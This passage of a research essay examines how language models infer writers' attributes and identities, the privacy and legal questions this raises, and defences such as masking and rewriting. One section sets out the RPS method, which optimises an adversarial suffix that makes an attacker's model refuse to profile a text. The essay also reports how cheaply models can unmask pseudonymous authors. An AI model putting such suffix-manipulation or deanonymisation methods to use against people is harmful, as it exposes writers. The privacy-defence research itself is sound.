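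Looking back through the diary helps a model only if the diary already contains something similar, so it can't help predict how the diarist will spell "colour" the first time the word comes up. A variable that represents the type of writer could help with that. Whether networks use such variables seems to depend on the task. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) cites studies that found them in tasks such as word association, and others that often did not find them.

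Researchers also disagree about whether Bayesian inference describes what language models do with a prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work arguing that it doesn't, and treats this as a question to test for each task. By contrast, a later paper is titled *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025). The second premise is therefore safest as a claim about an ideal predictor, which leaves open how real models work.

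### Correct answers and ordinary prediction

Models' correct guesses about age, location and other attributes are strong evidence for the third premise, that models infer these attributes, but no evidence for the fourth, that models use them when nobody asks.

In one experiment in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions something about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for the fact box from an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The model has to fill in fields such as gender, occupation and religion, which lets the researchers trace the computation behind each entry. The result can show how the model arrives at "male" when it has to give a gender, but not whether the same inference would affect its advice about a training routine.

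A probe that finds the attribute in the activations doesn't settle this either. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues, the networks whose summaries captured the hidden variable often failed to use it properly on unfamiliar questions. They did much better when the researchers supplied the correct rule for turning the variable into an answer.

The best reply comes from steering experiments. Changing the activations that represent a chatbot user's age or education changed the chatbot's answers in the dashboard study, and steering along a political direction changed the slant of essays. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to such interventions, treating prompts and steering as two ways to change a model's belief in a hidden concept. The fourth premise therefore has good support for some attributes in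 some models. Most of that evidence concerns chatbot users or politicians named in the prompt, and less of it concerns the unknown writer of an ordinary web page.

### One writer or several correlates

Guessing several attributes correctly doesn't require a model of a person. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that relatively simple classifiers can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. Three separate classifiers for age, sex and income could produce a profile from the same comments, but nothing in them would represent the person. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines a "user model" as the set of inferences a model makes about the user, so three unconnected classifiers would meet that definition.

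Some evidence suggests that models attach properties to particular people in a text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. When a text referred to someone again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low.

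This is a kind of binding, but it links only one property to one person, whereas the fifth premise requires a link between many properties of the same writer. The people also need not be writers. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the present-speaker representations overlap with ones taken from third-person stories. The model may have general machinery for tracking characters and apply it to users as well.

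Even when a model links several attributes to the same author, they may describe a type of author rather than an individual. The truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed would cover both a medical journal and a careful blogger. Two accountants in Leeds with the same age and politics could share a persona even if one is getting married and the other is getting divorced. Models that name familiar authors have learned something about individuals, but they gave those names when asked, and they can't identify people whose writing they haven't learned.

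A model may not settle even on a type of writer. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes averaging over all possible hidden concepts from choosing the most probable one and ignoring the rest. In the earlier spelling example, "queue" made the writer 53% likely to be British. Averaging gives "colour" a probability of 0.52, while choosing "British" gives it 0.95. Only choosing commits the model to one type of writer, but averaging gives better predictions if the model's probabilities are right.

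### Beliefs, aims and the octopus

The best-known objection to the sixth premise comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as the letters on a page, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out what the speaker wants, which concerns something outside language.

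In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply plausibly with the sort of praise B used to send. But when A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

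The story conflicts less with the earlier premises than it may seem. The octopus has learned B's verbal habits well enough to pass as B in everyday conversation, so it could have inferred many of B's attributes. Bender and Koller deny that it has access to what B means. They also warn that A finds the replies meaningful because A assumes that someone meant them, and this warning applies to researchers.

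One reply is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map word representations learned from text onto representations learned from images, accurately enough to retrieve the matching visual concepts. This weakens the claim that the octopus could learn nothing about coconuts, but does little to explain why someone mentions one. Another reply is that the argument's premise no longer holds for chatbots, whose training includes human ratings and often images. Bender and Koller accept that such data could let a system learn some aspects of meaning.

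Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn the objection into a limit on accuracy. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C everything else about the situation, including any earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

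The first part remains even when the reader knows the context, and only context can remove the second. The larger the total, the lower the best possible accuracy for readers who have only the utterance, however much text they have learned from. Suppose 60% of people who post "I finally finished my novel" want congratulations and the rest want criticism. If the post contains no other clue, no reader can guess right more than 60% of the time.

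Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Chinese television subtitles, where speakers often leave out pronouns that the scene makes obvious. They estimated that no method could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 93% of lines. A simple rule of copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I" got 85%, and probes on six models with up to 14 billion parameters did not do much better. However, the models were given single lines without the scene or the preceding dialogue, and a long post or conversation supplies some of that missing context. The theoretical limit also applies to people who read the same words, so it doesn't show that models in particular can't access intent.

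*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides more direct evidence about aims. In each test message, the sender presented something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The opening indicated whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, and the ending was identical in both versions. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe identified the aim every time, even with phrasings it wasn't trained on, while word counts did no better than chance. When the sender only implied the aim, by calling the object a birthday present or part of a portfolio, probes on six models were right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts.

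The Qwen model often didn't act on the aim that the probe could read. It offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who hoped for recognition. Steering reduced this to 2%, so at least one direction related to the aim could control the reply. But the experiment tested only two aims, in short, artificial messages. It supports the claim that models represent something a sender wants, which is much weaker than the claim that they represent one writer's set of beliefs and aims.

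### When the writer is hard to identify

In a typical forum post, one person supplies the facts, chooses the words and wants something from the reader. In other texts, different people fill these roles, so it is less clear whom a model would have to track.

Suppose a 26-year-old aide from Boston writes a speech for a 64-year-old senator from Iowa. The senator's life and public positions predict the next anecdote or promise. The aide's habits may predict the punctuation, if any of them remain when the aide tries to sound like the senator. A model that represents the author as an older Iowan is wrong about who wrote the words, but it predicts the speech better than if it represented the author as a young Bostonian.

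An encyclopedia page may have hundreds of editors, and its subject and the site's conventions are usually more useful for predicting the next sentence than facts about the editors. If a British editor wrote one paragraph and an American wrote the next, a model that assigns one nationality to the whole page will predict the spelling worse than a model that treats the paragraphs separately. This problem doesn't arise in Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, because each article has a single author.

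When a model predicts the text of a novel, it has to deal with both the characters' beliefs and the novelist's. A detective may be sure that the butler is guilty when the novelist has already decided that he is innocent. The model can use the detective's belief to predict the next line of dialogue, but predicting the next clue depends on what the novelist has planned. Separate representations for different speakers would help with the dialogue but wouldn't provide the novelist's plan.

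A fraudster posing as a bank imitates the bank's style but has a different aim. A model that tracks only the apparent sender will predict the polite greeting but not the request for a security code. To predict both, it has to represent the bank's style and the fraudster's aim. If an impersonator wrote exactly what the real person would have written, the impersonator's own attributes would be useless for prediction.

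When a chatbot rewrites someone's draft, the person supplies most of the facts and the chatbot most of the wording. A remark about a commute may still reveal where the person lives, but the spelling and sentence rhythm depend mainly on the chatbot. For a language model predicting the next word of the rewritten text, it may help most to infer which chatbot did the rewriting, rather than an attribute of any person.

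Because training data contains all these kinds of text, training rewards a model for representing whichever speaker, editor or source helps predict the next word, which is only sometimes a single human writer.

### Two decisive experiments

Researchers could test the fifth premise by changing a passage's stated author but not its text. Suppose a post opens with a paragraph that uses British spelling and mentions grandchildren and a pension, then says the poster copied that paragraph from a stranger's blog. If the model binds attributes to a writer, its predictions about the poster's nationality, age and income should return together to roughly what they were before the paragraph. If it only tracks separate correlates, those predictions would tend to persist or to fade at different rates. Researchers could measure this from the probabilities the model assigns to later words, without asking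 it about anyone.

Researchers could then look for activations that encode who wrote the paragraph and change only those. If attributes that weren't used to find the activations also changed from the stranger's to the poster's, the model would have a single representation that ties them together. If researchers could only change each attribute separately, the fifth premise would probably be false.

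The sixth premise needs a case in which beliefs and aims combine. Imagine diaries by people about to drive to a meeting. Some believe the bridge on the short route is open, and others wrongly believe it is closed. Some want to be on time, and others want an excuse to be late. Someone who wants to be on time will take the bridge if they think it is open and a detour if they think it is closed. Someone who wants an excuse will do the opposite.

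Researchers would change only the model's representation of the diarist's belief, from "open" to "closed". If the model merely associates closed bridges with detours, a detour should become more likely in every diary. If it represents what the diarist believes and wants, a detour should become more likely for the punctual drivers and less likely for the others. The result would be most convincing if the diaries implied what the drivers believe and want without stating it, and if the change did not affect the model's own answer about whether the bridge is open.

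## What inference adds to privacy concerns

A correct guess about a pregnancy or a home address can expose someone even if the model has no overall picture of that person. A wrong guess can also do harm. Lawmakers wrote most privacy rules for recorded facts, and those rules fit poorly when a model infers the fact on request from text that seemed harmless.

### Disclosure, memorisation and inference

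Suppose a woman in Melbourne posts on Reddit under an invented name, and a stranger asks a language model where she lives. If she once wrote "I live in Melbourne", she disclosed it herself and the model only has to find the sentence. If the model's training data included a page with her username and her city, the model may repeat what it memorised. If she only complained about waiting for a hook turn and the model answers "Melbourne", it has inferred the city from a comment that doesn't mention it.

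Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it receives. Removing every trace of the woman from the training data would not protect her from the stranger, because the model would still have learned from other people's writing where drivers make hook turns.

Recognising a familiar author is partly memorisation and partly inference, because the model uses what it learned from a person's other writing to name the author of a text it has never processed.

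### Deletion and consent

Deletion works well for a fact in a known place, such as a phone number on a web page. An inferred fact may not be written anywhere until somebody asks for it, so the writer can delete only the clues. Few people know which of their posts are clues, and the GraphProfiler study found that the posts that remain often reveal the same fact. Desai and colleagues note that deleting old posts also doesn't remove them from the weights of existing models.

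Consent has similar problems. Someone who chooses to publish a comment about traffic hasn't obviously agreed to reveal their city. Much of the data that makes the inference possible also comes from other people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could correctly infer someone's religion or sexual orientation purely from correlations in data about others. If thousands of people with a particular illness describe their diets, a model may learn to recognise the illness from a diet. Refusing to let any company train on their data won't protect someone who has never mentioned having the illness, because the model will be able to guess just as well without that data.

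### How well people foresee inferences

Consent would mean more if people could predict what their words reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 American adults could do this. Each participant read four short comments by invented Reddit users from the SynthPAI dataset and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes, such as age or income, from each comment. The researchers chose comments that each revealed only one attribute, according to the dataset's labels, but didn't tell the participants this.

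Participants were counted as correct if they answered "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute. They were right 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random choices among the five possible answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. 8% spotted all four attributes, and 14% missed all four. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

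The 48% is hard to interpret on its own, since someone who answered "very likely" to everything would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gave half the marks for spotting the right attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. The participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers. But giving the same answer every time, whether "likely" or "unlikely", would have earned 0.50, so the participants were only slightly better at telling what a text revealed than someone who hadn't read it.

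Some of the survey participants' apparent mistakes were reasonable. One comment began "Turning 30 was chill for me", and a model could infer from it that the writer drove a taxi. Participants who thought it revealed the writer's age lost marks. But the survey also told people to look for clues, which few of them would do in an ordinary conversation, so they may foresee even fewer of these inferences there.

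After learning which attribute each comment revealed, 44% of the participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% weren't concerned about any. The type of attribute made little difference. These figures may understate people's concern, because the comments were about invented people and the participants' own privacy wasn't at risk.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a guess from public posts can violate someone's privacy. In this theory, information flows appropriately if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor for treatment, but not with the patient's employer.

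Suppose a woman writes in a forum for expectant parents that she can no longer stand the smell of coffee. Her employer gives her posts to a model, which infers that she is pregnant. This doesn't break a rule that protects only private information, since anyone could read the posts. Under contextual integrity, it is a problem because the pregnancy has become known to an employer, who may use it to decide on a promotion. She could welcome the same guess from a pharmacy's chatbot that warns her about a medicine.

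In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the theory to answer the more pessimistic view that laws giving extra protection to sensitive data are pointless. That view assumes artificial intelligence can infer everything from everything, so any harmless fact might reveal a sensitive one. They reply that this assumption exaggerates what the models can do. They would keep categories such as health data, but would also judge who receives the information and for what purpose.

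The evidence on language models supports them on the first point. Models are good at guessing some attributes when they have enough text, but most of them couldn't recognize a teenager from 56 words about happiness. The harder problem for contextual integrity is that its norms come from established settings. Doctors and patients have had a long time to settle what a doctor may pass on, but people have hardly begun to agree on what a chatbot company may conclude from a conversation about homework.

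### Practical obscurity and the cost of searching

Information can be public and still be hard to find. In 1989, the US Supreme Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" for criminal records scattered among courthouses and police stations, which anyone could in theory have collected. Lermen and colleagues apply the idea to pseudonymous accounts, whose owners have relied on identification being too much work to do widely.

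Language models greatly reduce that work. Staab and colleagues estimate that their models inferred attributes at 1/100 of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time. Their readers needed about 13 minutes per profile, so one person working full-time would need more than a century to get through a million profiles. A model 240 times as fast would need about 900 hours, and running several copies at once would shorten that further.

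One view is that inference by language models changes little in principle, because investigators could already do the same work at greater cost. Lermen and colleagues agree that their system uses the same clues as a skilled investigator. Someone with a rich or powerful enemy was never safe behind a pseudonym, and publishing a revealing comment was always a risk.

The opposing view is that a change in cost changes who is at risk. A search is worth making when

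p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what the answer is worth to the searcher, and c is the cost. Suppose an investigator charges $1,000 and succeeds half the time. Hiring one makes sense only if the answer is worth more than $2,000. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching model cost at most $4 per profile, so with the same chance of success the answer has to be worth only $8. A government might pay thousands to unmask a leading dissident. Far more people would pay $8 to find out who insulted them.

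Language models reduce the effort of identifying a writer as well as the expense, and when checking takes a minute, an idle suspicion is enough reason to do it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) argues that reviewers who would never have investigated who wrote an anonymous paper may do so now that a chatbot makes it easy.

The second view seems right, and the first is also becoming less accurate. The same study found that models could use signs of authorship that human reviewers couldn't reliably detect. No investigator is familiar with the writing of as many people as Fable 5.2 can recognise.

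However, the cost of a guess doesn't include checking it. Someone who searches a million accounts will get many wrong names and may need a person to sort through them. A searcher who doesn't care about mistakes can skip the checking and leave other people to bear the consequences.

### Wrong inferences

A false inference reveals no secret, but people may act on it as if it were true. An insurer might charge someone more because a model wrongly labeled them as epileptic. The person may never learn why, and correcting the mistake may mean giving up some privacy, such as by showing the insurer their medical records.

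When a model misidentifies the author of a post, it can harm someone who has never used the site where the post appeared. If the Hacker News accounts that Lermen and colleagues' model misidentified had belonged to harassers, the people wrongly named could have faced accusations over posts they had never read. Being careful about their own writing would not have protected them.

Merely questioning whether someone wrote a text can damage their reputation. In May 2026, for example, a writer faced accusations of having used AI for a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta*, which published it, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine. The author was later cleared. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early in asking a model, since current models detect AI-written prose about as well as specialised software.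 But even an accurate detector can't prove who wrote a particular story, and a writer has few ways to prove that it is their own.

Some wrong inferences come from how developers define what they want to infer. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex trait to fit whatever data are easy to get. In one example, developers collect the profiles of social media users who state their party, train a model to tell the parties apart, and apply it to everyone else. The model may do well in tests on other people who state a party, but it will also assign a party to someone who supports neither, and those tests can't reveal the error.

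### The law of inferred data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whether or not that person supplied it. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so the definition includes opinions about someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also treats inferences as personal data.

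The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation can't use this data unless a specific exemption applies, such as the person's explicit consent. None of the eight attributes in the 2023 Reddit experiment is on the list, although a place of birth may suggest someone's ethnic origin.

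A case from Lithuania, C-184/20, established that data can belong to a special category because of what they reveal indirectly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. That name can reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that publishing it counts as processing special-category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

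A company that uses a model to infer users' religion from their posts must therefore meet the stricter rules, even if many of its guesses are wrong. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) had already reached a similar conclusion about using machine learning to turn ordinary data into special-category data. But if any text that could reveal a sensitive fact counts as special-category data, a capable enough model would bring almost every diary and forum post under the stricter rules. The Lithuanian case involved a simple deduction from one name, and the ruling doesn't specify how probable an inference has to be for the rules to apply.

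A company may also not know that its system is making such inferences. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* raised this problem in 2018, before chatbots were common. A chatbot's activations can contain information about a user's sex or education that nobody asked for. It isn't clear how a regulator would detect this information, or when it should legally count as an inference.

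People can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right is awkward to apply to guesses. In *Nowak*, the Court said that a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the answers are an accurate record of what the candidate knew. A company could similarly argue that "70% likely to have diabetes" is an accurate record of its model's estimate, even if the person doesn't have the disease.

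Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* proposed a remedy for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, but that organisations use for important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. A lender that guessed applicants' incomes from their spelling would probably fail the first test, even if its guesses were accurate.

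No EU law contains this right in general form. The right would also do little about a stalker who uses a chatbot, because it is aimed at organisations that make decisions about people. The GDPR has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover purely personal or household activities.

The EU is now revising the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data and linked the change to a recent court ruling on pseudonymised data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EU data protection regulators objected in February 2026 that the change would significantly narrow the definition, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on its own version on 21 October 2026.

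According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Council would keep the definition of personal data but add an article on pseudonymised data. The same data could be personal for the organisation that holds the key to the pseudonyms, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. Under the GDPR's preamble, the cost and time of identification already help determine which means are reasonably likely. If a model can identify the author of a pseudonymous post for a few dollars, more recipients will have such means, and fewer will be able to treat the data as non-personal.

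The Council's text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb objects to the text, which it reads as presuming that companies have a legitimate interest in such use and so don't need consent. On that reading, companies could use posts and chats from decades ago without consent. None of this is law yet. The Council can begin negotiations with the European Parliament only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

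The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states address inferences directly. California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences. Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 to give people access to inferences about them starting in July 2026. These laws apply to businesses, so they do little about individuals who use a model to investigate someone.

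### Documented and feared uses

Companies have used inferred attributes for years, mostly without language models. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe social media platforms that infer users' interests, behaviour and political views and sell advertisers the chance to target those users. Some lenders estimate creditworthiness partly from unconventional data, and insurers often use credit scores to set premiums. These practices show that inferences have a market, though much of the evidence behind those inferences isn't text.

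Evidence of government use of language models is more limited. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was supposed to look for discussion of protests and other political topics and send reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The case suggests an interest in surveillance, but doesn't establish that a model identified any anonymous writers.

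The clearest cases of language models identifying people who expected anonymity come from researchers. Li identified six scientists in a collection of published interviews, and Lermen and colleagues later identified nine in the same collection. Lermen and colleagues also warn that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, companies could link forum posts to customer records, and stalkers could find their victims. They present these as possibilities and document no cases. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which language models researched people online and wrote deceptive emails to them. Recipients clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. Although this was only a test, it makes personalised fraud a more immediate concern than the other risks.

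The same methods could also expose people who deceive the public. Business Standard suggests using them to find propaganda accounts that belong to one operator. Investigators already do this by hand, comparing writing styles and posting patterns. Using the new methods for this is only a proposal, and they may work worst against well-organised campaigns, whose operators can hide their style by having a language model write their posts. An ordinary user who writes their own posts on two accounts would be easier to catch.

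## Protecting writers from inference

Privacy law does little to stop a private individual from profiling a stranger, so writers who want to stay anonymous depend mainly on technical defences. They can change a text before posting it, or hope the company behind a model will refuse to profile them. To test a defence, researchers use a model as the attacker and compare how often it guesses correctly with and without the defence.

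### Masking names, places and numbers

Anonymisation software usually masks certain kinds of words. In the 2023 Reddit experiment, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure. It replaced names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, other numbers and sums of money with asterisks, and even masked words such as "husband". GPT-4 then guessed five attributes from the remaining text.

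After anonymization software had processed the text, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Such software can remove the word "Melbourne", but it leaves in clues like "hook turn" and regional slang. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy by how hard human readers found each attribute to infer.

| Difficulty for human readers | Original comments | Masked comments | Drop in points |
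|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

Masking worked best when the text more or less stated the answer, and generally less well when the clues were subtle. Level 4 is an exception because those cases often depended on looking up something such as a local event, and the tool masks the names of events. The small drop at level 5 is weak evidence because it seems to be a change from nine right answers to eight, out of 13.

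### Rewriting with a simulated attacker

Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If software masks only the 25, a reader can still work out the writer's age from the iPhone's release in 2007. Editing software would detect this if it checked what the remaining text revealed.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built such an editor from two language models. The first guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning. The second removes or blurs the details behind those guesses. This repeats until the first model makes no more guesses or the text has been through a set number of rounds.

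They tested it on 426 of the original 520 Reddit profiles, each with no more than about 700 words, and used GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time on the original comments, 66.3% after Azure's masking, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments five times without the simulated attacker's guesses, the final attacker's accuracy was about ten points higher than with them.

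No rewriting could bring the attacker's 41.6% accuracy down to zero, because an attacker who guesses a person's sex at random will be right about half the time. In some cases, GPT-4 removed every direct sign that a writer was a woman, and the attacker still guessed correctly because she was discussing shades of lipstick. Guesses about location also became less precise. After three rounds, the attacker named the right country 46.1% of the time but the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% for cities after masking. Knowing only the country leaves far more possible authors than knowing the city.

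Fifty people rated sample masked and rewritten versions of invented comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's rewrites averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for masking. Further rounds of rewriting gave more protection but kept less of the meaning, with that score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

In the main test, GPT-4 was both the simulated attacker and the final attacker. This may have made the method look more effective than it is, because the method removed the clues that GPT-4 can detect. Staab and colleagues also tried other final attackers and considered the main results representative.

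A writer who uses a commercial model for this also has to send the unprotected text to the company that runs it. A version of Llama 3.1 that people can run on their own hardware did almost as well as GPT-4. *GRASP* (2026) trains a small model to rewrite texts, guess attributes and judge whether a rewrite is still readable and faithful.

### Targeted rewriting and suffixes that cause refusals

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, gave the rewriting model more guidance. Their method, TRACE, first measures how much weight a small Llama model puts on each word when it is about to guess an attribute. TRACE then gives the rewriting model the words with the most weight and a step-by-step account of how an attacker might infer the attribute.

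They also developed a defence called RPS that leaves the text alone and adds a short suffix to make the attacker's model refuse. A program changes a few tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the changes that raise this score:

score = log P(first token is "I") + β × log P(second token signals refusal, given that the first is "I")

Tokens that signal refusal include "cannot" and "apologize". The parameter β sets how much the second token counts. The table shows the percentage of attributes that five attackers guessed correctly for SynthPAI's invented Reddit users. GPT-4o rewrote the text for both the 2024 method and TRACE.

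| Attacker | No defence | 2024 rewriting method | TRACE | RPS suffix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 35.3 | 30.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 41.5 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 | 43.9 | 34.7 | not tested |

TRACE protected these users better than the 2024 method, but it didn't do better in every test. On another set of invented comments, with GPT-4o as both rewriter and attacker, the attacker guessed correctly 26.7% of the time after TRACE and 25.7% after the 2024 method. TRACE also changed the texts more. A language model scored the rewritten texts out of 100 for meaning and readability. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, TRACE scored 86.7, close to the 2024 method's 88.3. With GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 80.8 and the 2024 method 91.7.

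Rewriting protected some attributes much better than others. With a larger Llama 2 model as the attacker, TRACE cut accuracy from 73.6% to 6.9% for location and from 51.1% to 17.0% for occupation, but only from 51.3% to 41.3% for income. Accuracy for sex fell from 79.3% to 52.8%. If about half the writers were women, 52.8% is close to chance, so little evidence of sex can have remained in the rewritten text. Yan and colleagues nonetheless count sex among the attributes that rewriting can't fully protect, since the attacker has only two answers to choose from.

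The suffix's near-zero scores don't show that it would protect writers from every model. RPS requires the probabilities that a model gives to each token, so the researchers couldn't use it on GPT-4o or Gemini. One suffix, built using three Llama models, also worked on two other Llama models, holding accuracy to 0% and 6.9%. But Qwen2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the researchers used a different kind of suffix that pushed it towards wrong answers, lowering its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

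A suffix leaves all the clues in the text, so it offers no protection from a human reader or from a model that doesn't respond to it. RPS scored about 98% for similarity of meaning because it doesn't change the writer's words, but that score doesn't measure how a post ending in a string of odd tokens would look to other people.

### Paraphrasing to hide an author's name

These defences hide an author's attributes, but not necessarily their identity. A rewrite can remove someone's age and city but keep the habits of phrasing that identify them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes ordinary paraphrasing, which may preserve an author's style, from authorship obfuscation, which is meant to make the author harder to identify.

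Desai and colleagues tested obfuscation on the texts from their naming experiments. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable without changing the content or meaning. Argon rewrote every text twice, and Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author. The table gives the percentage they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Attacker | Before | After |
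|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2 | 14.9–15.6 |
| Published peer reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5 | 14.8–15.2 |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6 | 15.8 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly two-thirds of the correct answers for the unpublished reviews, but only about a tenth for the papers. The difference makes sense if models identify a paper's authors mainly from its content, which a paraphrase keeps. The large drop for the reviews suggests that wording mattered more there, but only six people wrote them, so the result may not apply to other reviewers.

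Paraphrasing protected well-known authors the least. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after paraphrasing. Changing the wording is a poor defence for these writers, and changing the plot or subject would mean writing a different story.

### What ordinary AI editing hides

Many people already use chatbots to polish their writing, without meaning to hide anything. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) measured how much this obscures the writer. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini either rephrase texts or correct the grammar and syntax, then applied classifiers trained on unedited writing. Accuracy, measured by F1, fell by about six points on average but stayed above chance. Editing removed some known signs of the writer's sex, such as women's more frequent use of words about anxiety, but kept others,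 such as differences in the use of articles like "the". Editing also had less effect when the classifiers had all of a person's essays instead of one at a time.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a follow-up by largely the same team, found a similar average drop. A six-point drop matters more because the classifiers weren't very accurate to begin with. The last column of the table shows how much of their advantage over random guessing they lost.

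| Trait | F1, original | F1, edited | F1, random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Editing hid nearly all of the classifiers' evidence about age and more than a third of their evidence about the other traits. The figures for age, sex and party come from speeches in the US Congress, so they may not apply to casual posts. An attacker who trained a classifier on edited text might recover some of the lost accuracy.

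The errors were also systematic, with the classifiers labelling writers as older, male and Democratic more often after their text had been edited. A young Republican woman who has a chatbot edit her writing may be harder to profile correctly, but she is also more likely to be given a false profile.

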